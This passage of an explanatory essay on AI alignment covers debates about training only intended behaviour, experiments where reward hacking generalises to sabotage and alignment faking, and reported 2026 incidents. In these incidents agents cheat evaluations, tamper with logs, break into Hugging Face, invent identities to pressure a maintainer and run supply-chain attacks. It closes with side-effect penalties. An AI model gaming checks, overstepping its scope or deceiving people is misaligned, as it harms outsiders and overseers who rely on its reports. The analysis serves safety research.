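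He then named three pressures that worried him in amplification. People in the group may deliberately optimise for something to compete with other projects, and be unable to control that optimisation. Ideas and habits that spread well may prevail in the group whether or not they are useful. Harmful goal-directed reasoning may also appear in a person's behaviour, at random or in particular situations. He believed there were plausible approaches to all three but said he was still struggling with them. The critic was wrong about what Christiano claimed but right that the pressures exist. The exchange didn't settle whether anyone can remove them, which is an empirical question.

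### The breeding argument in 2025

Christiano later called breeding the better analogy, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought people bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones ran the programme, he expected the programme to break down only far beyond that range. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which relies on the comparison with natural selection. A critic complained online that the book had no answer to the breeding argument.

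A MIRI employee answered with the example of tigers, giving a personal view described as probably mostly representative of MIRI's position. Tigers are bright orange, but the animals they hunt can barely tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see but left them conspicuous to humans, because nothing selected for how they looked to humans. The employee expected AI training to likewise shape only the characteristics that developers know to check. Even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways, could not produce pugs without breathing problems. On this view, many different internal designs would pass the same tests, and most would not be what the developers had in mind.

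Another participant objected to the step from "many designs would pass" to "we will probably get a bad one". Neural networks strongly tend to learn simple functions, so training does not pick at random from everything that fits the data. Separate training runs often produce similar results. The objector thought the difficulty was in choosing data for which the simplest fit is also the intended behaviour, and did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe.

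This improves on counting possible designs, but it doesn't solve the problem of the agent in the maze, because "go to red things" is at least as simple as "go to doors". By the end, both sides doubted that anyone knows how to choose sufficient data for a very advanced system. They disagreed mainly about how predictable training is when the data are known, which researchers can test on present models.

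### Narrow training with broad effects

Several experiments have trained a model on one narrow behaviour and then looked for changes elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave finished language models further training, called fine-tuning, on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o went from rarely writing insecure code to doing so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0%. When asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humanity.

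In a control experiment, the effect did not appear when the user in the examples deliberately asked for insecure code, according to a referee's summary in the peer-review file for Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause the broad change. It seems to matter that the assistant is harming someone who trusted it, though Nature Asia's English release says that how the behaviour spreads between tasks remains unclear.

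*Emergent misalignment* reports another version of the experiment, in which a model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger was present. The model's other bad behaviour then appeared only with the trigger too, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

These models learned from examples, so the experiment shows that imitation can also produce extras. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested reward directly by using reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that they could cheat at. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims. Jose and Stastny, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then ran a simpler version of the experiment on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

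One experiment used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. The instructions hinted at both tricks. Control models were trained on a version in which neither trick worked. Afterwards, another AI system judged each model's behaviour in 101 scenarios designed to draw out misconduct. Two further tests gave the model a chance to use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and to frame a colleague so that the firm would expand the model's own trading programme. The final score averages ten measures from these tests.

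By the end of training, the runs that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time. Misalignment scores rose in these runs as the cheating began, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. The reward depended only on whether tests passed and had nothing to do with blackmail or colleagues, but the model also changed in ways the tests could not detect.

The size of the change depended on what the model was told during training. When the instructions said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had not learned to. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same with this method, called inoculation prompting, but researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Where the method works, it supports Christiano's reply that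 developers can shape what a system learns, because the same rewarded behaviour led to different results under different instructions.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this reassurance in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to accept the idea, as it spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Then they trained it on the flawed tests without the reassuring instructions, and it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. Its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. If the documents made no difference and every ordering of the nine runs were equally likely, the probability of the two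 groups not overlapping, in either direction, would be about 1.6%.

 Jose and Stastny's own test, which compares the groups' average scores, gives 0.8%.

A further experiment by Jose and Stastny suggests why. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Cheating does not normally change how this model answers ethical questions, but after training on the documents and then on the flawed tests, it gave markedly more answers that judged actions by their consequences. Their explanation is that documents can create a new link between two traits but do not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that the model presumably picked up from ordinary text. Rewarding one trait then also strengthens the traits linked to it, including unwanted ones.

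These results come from one model and one set of tasks, with fairly light training on the documents, and Jose and Stastny acknowledge that more extensive training might work better. The tests measure only behaviour, so they can't show whether the model contains a learned optimiser in Hubinger's sense or has just picked up a broad tendency to behave badly. The model trained on the reassuring documents is awkward for the breeding argument, because it turned out worse than the others even though a developer who questioned it before the final stage of training would have expected it to turn out better.

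## How often present-day agents do more than they were asked

Jose and Stastny gave their model flawed tests to see what it would learn from them. In 2026, testers also found commercial models overstepping their tasks, though nobody had tried to make them do so. Most of these cases involve agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, running commands and using other software.

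The cases mix two kinds of failure. An agent can cheat by passing the check for X without doing X, as a program would if it looked up stored answers to the test scrambles instead of solving the cube. It can also do X but add an unrequested Y, like the solver with the hidden phone signal.

Many of the 2026 cases fall in between. The agent pursues X by going outside its authorised scope, the set of actions and targets that its operators permitted for the task, and often doesn't achieve X. Such an agent fails the effects reading of "only X" because it does things its users would reject. It may still pass the selection and aims readings if it did all of those things for the sake of X. In that case, it is more like the system that takes over the user's other computers to find shorter cube solutions than the one that hides a transmitter.

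### Passing the check without doing the task

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when it tested the model in June. Its test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

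METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. As a result, the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored those runs.

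| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the four runs. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which could underrate a model that was able to do a task honestly but took a shortcut. When METR discarded the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the long tasks, and it considers none of its estimates under the three scoring methods robust. METR believes that the prompts and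 the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate describes a model's behavior in a particular test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, under rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating more broadly than METR does, as any out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that the model takes as a shortcut to its goal. AISI's rates therefore include agents that attacked the wrong machine as well as agents that looked up the answer.

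Every model that AISI tested attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear relationship between capability and cheating rate, and concluded that the details of training make a large difference. That fits Christiano's view that developers can influence what a system learns, although none of these developers had brought the rate to zero.

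Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of this may be genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

In one case, AISI asked a model to find a string in a simulated environment but had accidentally made the task impossible. The model tried to get the string another way, by running code on an outside internet service to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

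### Breaking into Hugging Face

A much larger case of cheating harmed an outside company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

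The agents were assigned a set of exercises called ExploitGym and ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. But according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days on ways to make the scorer accept such cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined, grew out of this effort.

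The agents aimed to learn how the scorer worked. According to the investigators' report, as quoted by Willison (2026), they seem to have prioritized tricking the scorer over finding legitimate solutions. Many were already very confident that their own task was impossible.

The agents therefore broke in to get a better score from the checker, whereas OpenAI wanted agents that could solve the exercises. This looks more like reward hacking than like a Y-optimiser pursuing an unrelated goal. The evidence about motive comes from the agents' own transcripts and messages, so it can't exclude other motives, but reward hacking is enough to explain what happened.

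The agents were reading each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent. The proportion that joined the attack, 700 out of 1,200, therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 58% chance of joining one. For estimating how often this happens, the incident is closer to one event than to 700.

### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

AISI had its own incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across ten of the runs. The breakdown below is based on its figures.

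| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, as well as accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) lists seven of them in a single run.

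AISI had asked for a protected piece of data from inside the simulated network. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

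AISI judged that the agents did all this to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The extra actions didn't help, since according to Schneier, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge in every run where it overstepped. The checker would have given these runs no credit, and a developer who looked only at scores would have seen ordinary failures.

AISI accepts part of the blame because it deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. These problems explain only some of the behaviour, since some agents overstepped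 even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

Wrong instructions played a larger part in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, all from cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. The evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent that believes such a statement may attack a real company while trying to do exactly what its instructions allow. The attack would be unwanted, but it would be weaker evidence of the agent's aims than the invented identities in AISI's runs. Even in those runs, AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

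### GPT-6 Astra

After these incidents, AISI tested for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where no agent could reach a real target. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models. The agents had to carry out a security test, and AISI recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, filters designed to block such activity.

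In 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The agents had not been instructed to carry out these attacks. Astra seems to have used them as another way to pursue its assigned goal, because Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the model proposing one after a summary of earlier failed attempts.

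Completing an attack requires skill as well as willingness, so a weaker model could score zero because it tried and failed. This probably explains some of the gap between the models, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities, such as deceiving developers with fake identities, more often than the two older models.

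AISI then tried the easiest remedy for overreach, clearer wording, with stricter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet. According to Punto Informatico, Astra justified some attacks as not dangerous or not forbidden.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The approval-seeking assistant described earlier should also ask first, and a person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. Nobody in the simulation could say no, so the 29.2% partly measures how Astra interprets a vague answer. This still matters in real use, because people who give an agent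 a long task are often not there to answer its questions.

By contrast, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks taken from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for higher-severity misaligned behaviour. The card also includes a test of whether Astra would decline to exploit a planted opportunity during difficult ExploitGym problems, the same exercises that led to the Hugging Face incident.

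The two results are compatible, because Astra may overstep less than Sol across everyday coding work but more on a hard security task with an open-ended scope. Suppose 99.9% of an agent's tasks are everyday ones and 0.1% are hard security tasks, where overreach is most dangerous. If a new model lowers the rate of overreach from 1% to 0.5% on everyday tasks but raises it from 6% to 29% on the security tasks, its overall rate still falls from about 1.0% to about 0.5%.

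OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the type of work it had done. Poor reporting makes overstepping worse, because users can object to an unrequested action only if they find out about it.

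In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to passages from its safety document quoted in Zvi's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi regards similar scores as lost ground because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This limits what an overreaching agent can do to outsiders, even if the agent is no less likely to overreach.

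### From tests to ordinary use

None of these percentages estimates how often an agent oversteps for an ordinary user. AISI's July runs combined open internet access with disabled filters, a configuration the public can't buy. Disabling the filters shows what a model will attempt when nothing blocks it, but overstates how much would get through in normal service. The tasks are also unusual. An agent told to break into certain computers is more likely to attack the wrong ones than an agent preparing a spreadsheet.

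AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more inventive and more transgressive solutions. Impossible tasks may be more common than they seem. AISI created its own by accident, and ordinary users do the same when they ask an agent to fix a bug in code it has no permission to change, or to find a document that doesn't exist.

Simulations add another uncertainty, which AISI considers the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that notices signs of a simulation might behave worse than usual because nothing real is at stake, or better because it expects someone to be watching. AISI concluded from the transcripts and the earlier incidents that Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The July runs give some support to this, since the people Mythos 5 tried to deceive were real. But those were tests too, and AISI has seen no clear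 indication of similar activity outside testing.

Searches of large collections of transcripts give much lower rates. After its incidents, Anthropic scanned a collection of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is fewer than one in two million of the transcripts reviewed, compared with about one in five of Mythos 5's runs at AISI. The rates differ so much partly because Anthropic counted only severe incidents and partly because AISI ran one hard challenge repeatedly. Anthropic's figure is also too low if Claude missed any serious cases.

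A low rate can still mean many incidents when agents do many tasks. At a rate of one incident per two million tasks, a service that handled 20 million tasks a day would have ten incidents a day. Rates this low are also hard to measure in advance. If some kind of failure never occurred in a test of 54,000 tasks, the developer could be 95% confident only that its rate was below about 1 in 18,000, assuming the test tasks resembled real ones and the monitor missed nothing.

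In everyday use, an agent might overreach by deleting files it was only supposed to read, or by giving itself more access than it needs. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments for unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and attempts to get round controls, and found all of these significantly less likely than with Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, rejects using such results to support broad claims about alignment, because the tests cover mundane tasks. The objection is fair if the claim is that Astra will behave well everywhere, but mundane tasks are the right ones to test for someone who wants to know whether a coding agent will delete their files. OpenAI later revised its card to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

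Fewer flags could also mean that a model has become better at avoiding them. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol, but OpenAI reports that Astra is also less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The lower count is probably good news, but it would be stronger evidence of better behaviour if Astra's reasoning were as open to inspection as Sol's.

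These counts include only extras that somebody knew how to recognise. AISI's monitor looked for known ways of cheating, and AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it test Astra. It describes spotting kinds of failure that earlier models have not shown as "an urgent and open technical question".

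## Writing "only" into the objective: penalties for side effects and preference for small solutions

A developer can't test for extras that nobody has thought of, but might be able to penalize all of them at once. The training objective would reward X and subtract a measure of everything else the system changes. Alternatively, the developer could look for the smallest program that achieves X, hoping that it is too small to do anything else.

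### Low impact and limited tasks

Yudkowsky wrote about the penalty idea on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, before his exchange with Christiano. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) describes a system that carries out short-term goals set by its users instead of making its own long-term plans. For example, it could paint all cars pink without filling its whole future with pink-painted cars.

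Arbital's *Low impact* proposes that an AI system avoid disastrous side effects by avoiding all large ones. Its example is the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which enchanted broomsticks keep filling a cauldron after it overflows, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. If the reward depends only on the probability that the cauldron is full, even a rise from 99.9% to 99.99% justifies adding more water, because flooding the floor doesn't reduce the reward. A penalty for the flood would give the broomsticks a reason to stop. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists other limits, such as forbidding a system to model minds in much detail, which would presumably make it worse at manipulating people.

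A commenter on *Low impact*, apparently Christiano, replied that nobody has to spell out every prohibition if the agent has enough information to predict human judgments. Yudkowsky answered that he had not assumed an explicit list. He worried that developers would fail to teach the agent the whole category of things to avoid. The category would have to be simple enough to train, allow the few drastic acts he thought might be necessary, and remain reliable when a strong search turned up odd cases at its edges.

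Others doubted the goal itself. One researcher argued that "without undesirable side effects" hides most of the complexity of human values, so the two-strawberries task might be harder to specify than it looks. Another objected that people want AGI in order to have a large, beneficial impact, and preferred to speak of avoiding side effects. A supporter of low impact replied that he was thinking of a modest use, such as a system that answers technical questions about alignment. Low impact suits that job much better than "win this war", which can't be done without many side effects.

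### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of such a penalty. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β × d(s₁; s₁′),

where r is the reward for taking action a in state s, s₁ is the state that results, and s₁′ is a baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent should walk round a vase if that costs only a few steps, but it should still break eggs when asked for an omelette. A penalty allows both, because the reward for the omelette can outweigh it, whereas a flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette.

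Their measure is based on what the agent can still bring about. The reachability of state z from state s is

R(s; z) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to z and γ is at most 1. If γ = 1, this is simply the best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0),

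where |S| is the number of states.

A robot starts at the top left of a grid with two rows of three squares. The goal is at the top right, with a vase in the square between them, and the bottom row is empty. The robot can reach the goal in two moves by walking through the vase or in four by going round it. There are six states with a broken vase, one for each position of the robot, and five with an intact vase, because the robot can't enter the vase's square without breaking it. The robot can reach all 11 states while the vase is intact, but only six once it is broken, so with γ = 1 breaking the vase gives d = 5/11, or about 0.45.

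Suppose reaching the goal is worth 50 points and each move subtracts one. Without a penalty, the robot scores 48 by breaking the vase and 46 by going around it. The penalty, which the designer can specify without mentioning vases, is applied once and lowers the short route's score to 48 − 0.45β, so the robot takes the detour if β is above 4.4.

A simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so it penalizes breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Relative reachability does better, but each further break still adds less to the penalty. If a robot can break each of many vases independently, the first break puts half of all the arrangements out of reach, the second another quarter, and the tenth about a thousandth. The penalty therefore gives a robot that has broken nine vases little reason to spare the tenth.

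### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline, the world as the agent found it, can reward the agent for preventing changes that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The robot can reach its goal without touching the sushi, but with relative reachability and this baseline, it took the sushi off the belt, which prevented anyone from eating it.

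Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted removes this incentive but creates another, which is to undo the task after collecting the reward. In a second gridworld, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the robot earns its reward by lifting the vase off. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The robot therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Versions that penalize only making states permanently unreachable avoid this, because rescuing the vase doesn't make any state unreachable.

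Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The robot receives one penalty for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this baseline when they revised their paper. It needs a correction for delayed harm, since a vase that the robot has just placed on the belt is still intact one step later. The designer has to use a model of the environment to simulate and compare the futures with and without the action.

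This baseline still fails where doing nothing would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent stopped steering, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but it only applies to driving, and somebody would have to find a default for every other task.

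### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues also changed what the penalty measures. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect under the i-th of these, starting with action a in state s and counting later rewards for less. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

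and the agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s),

where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets the weight. They call this attainable utility preservation.

In the vase grid, we can use two auxiliary rewards: one point for every step on which the vase is intact, and one for every step the robot spends on its starting square. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, doing nothing is worth 10 under each reward. Walking into the vase lowers the first by 9 and the second by 0.9, so the penalty is 9.9. Stepping down towards the detour lowers only the second, by 0.9. Dividing by the scale of 20 gives penalties of 0.495 and 0.045. Over the whole journey, the penalties add up to about 0.6 for the short route and 0.18 for the detour.

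The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch can do more than one that is switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would let it resist correction without penalty. Penalizing gains would also discourage the cube-solving system from taking over the user's other computers, since those would help it pursue almost any goal.

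They tested the method in five gridworlds, with auxiliary rewards drawn at random. The full version avoided the side effect in all five. When they penalized only losses in the agent's ability to earn these rewards, the agent disabled its off switch. When they used the world without the agent as the baseline, the agent rescued the vase and then put it back. When they varied the number of auxiliary rewards in one gridworld, five were enough. This supports their central idea that very different goals depend on many of the same things, so preserving the ability to pursue some of them tends to preserve the ability to pursue the rest.

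However, the test worlds were tiny, and the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of them. Exact relative reachability requires a calculation for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds. A heavy penalty can also stop the agent from doing its task. In Turner's tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and left a net reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never went to the goal when λ was above 1.

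### Penalties for language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished systems. Some recent work builds penalties into how agents learn or choose actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies Turner's formula to coding agents. It replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from weaker AI models that review each proposed action, and it penalizes the action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default.

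In their main test, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Their method then chose the patch with the best balance of effort and penalty. After each choice it adjusted the weight of the penalty by the rule

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 if the chosen patch was flawed and 0 if not, α is the rate of flawed patches that the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

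| How the patch was chosen | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stays close to its targets, but it preserves little of the agent's usefulness. Using the thorough patch for one issue in 11, chosen at random, and the minimal patch for the rest would also accept 5% flawed patches and solve about 13.5% of the issues. Using the reviewers' scores instead solved two or three more issues out of 300, a gain of less than one percentage point. The method did better in a text-based adventure game, where setting a target of 15% cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's reward.

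A narrower approach is to penalise specific actions, though this covers only the unwanted actions that somebody has written a rule against. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on command-line tasks and penalised destructive commands, which they detected with fixed rules. The penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The success rate was low both with the penalty (9.7%) and without it (12.2%), and the difference was within the noise. When they trained with a penalty and no reward for success, the agent learned to do nothing in every run.

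*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied agents that change shared code as a favour to one another, without the required review, and sometimes break a third team's software. Penalising harmful favours cut their share of all favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks on which agents did favours fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. That works out to a fall in harmful favours from 34% of tasks to 17%, and a rise in harmless ones from about 44% to 54%. The penalty mostly changed how the agents helped, but it depended on tests that could detect damage to the third team.

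*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids the choice of baseline by comparing an agent's actions with what the user permitted. It defines collateral damage as

W \ A,

the set of changes W that the agent made, minus the set A that the user authorised. A request to reply to a customer's email, for example, doesn't authorise a comment on the linked internal ticket. Across 11 models and 201 office tasks, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. Many of those tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and any change made before asking the user counted against the agent. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate among runs that achieved the goal was 4.1%.

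A trainer could use the number of unauthorised changes as the penalty d. Someone would first have to write A for every task, which is feasible for email and calendars but much harder for an open-ended project. The measure would also penalise unrequested bug fixes that the user welcomes.

### Whether a penalty would detect the phone signal

None of these measures would reliably detect the hidden transmission from the cube solver. After the radio waves have left the computer, the program can still reach every state it could reach before, so relative reachability stays the same. A description of the world detailed enough to include each wave would show a permanent change, but it would also show one from the heat of a clean solver. Attainable utility could penalize the transmission if somebody receives it and later gives the agent more power, but only if the model predicted this, which would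 require it to include phone networks and the person at the other end. If the signal only gives away the user's password, the user is harmed, but both formulas track the agent's abilities rather than the user's.

In the notation of the first section, p and p′ still tie:

L(p) + βd(p) = L(p′) + βd(p′).

The list of authorised changes doesn't help either, because it covers recorded actions such as sending an email, not the timing of a memory access. Overman and Bayati's reviewers might notice something odd in the code. If they don't, and nobody finds the signal later, the program counts as safe and the rule for λ makes the system slightly less cautious next time. Overman and Bayati say that their method, which controls a long-run rate, is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

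Penalties are more useful against harm that comes from competition for resources, such as the harm to neglected attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. But they work only through the training objective, so a Y-optimiser could learn to keep the measured side effects small and pursue Y in ways that the measure misses.

### The smallest program that does X

A preference for small programs would break the tie between the two cube solvers. Suppose training minimises

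L(p) + μ × (length of p).

The transmitter takes extra instructions, so p′ is longer than p, and any positive μ makes p the better program. This works even if nobody knows about radio waves, which is an advantage over the impact measures, at least when the extra behavior comes from a separate piece of code.

However, a program can do something extra without being any longer. Suppose a solver contains 100 places where it could read two items from memory in either order without affecting its moves or its length. Those choices allow 2¹⁰⁰ programs of the same size, and a system could hide a 100-bit message in the order of memory accesses by choosing among them. Even the smallest solver could carry a message this way if several solvers tied for smallest.

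Developers also have no practical way to find the smallest solution. For example, a circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops, and there are about 10⁷⁵ ways to choose and connect just 20 two-input gates in a circuit with ten inputs. The theoretical question is whether the smallest solution would be safe if someone had it.

### Whether a minimal circuit can contain a harmful optimiser

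In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon, his term for a Y-optimiser that predicts well only while doing so serves its own ends. Someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, and uses it to make further predictions, may find a daemon.

Intuitively, the smallest circuit that solves a prediction problem could not be a daemon. A daemon has to work out both the prediction and whether predicting well serves its goals. Replacing the second calculation with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and never stops doing so. Circuits suit this argument because they have no loops, so extra computation takes extra gates. A short computer program can run for a very long time, and a preference for short programs would not penalise that.

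The intuition is hard to prove. Christiano points out that someone could scramble a daemon's circuit so thoroughly that no efficient method could separate the part that predicts from the part that schemes. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

One definition of "solves a problem" fixes a distribution of inputs x and a score R(x, C(x)) between −1 and 1 for the output of a circuit C, and accepts any circuit whose average score is at least 0. If R gives acceptable scores to harmful outputs, the smallest accepted circuit may produce them. Christiano's side of the discussion conceded that ruling this out requires an assumption about R and the inputs that is very hard to state.

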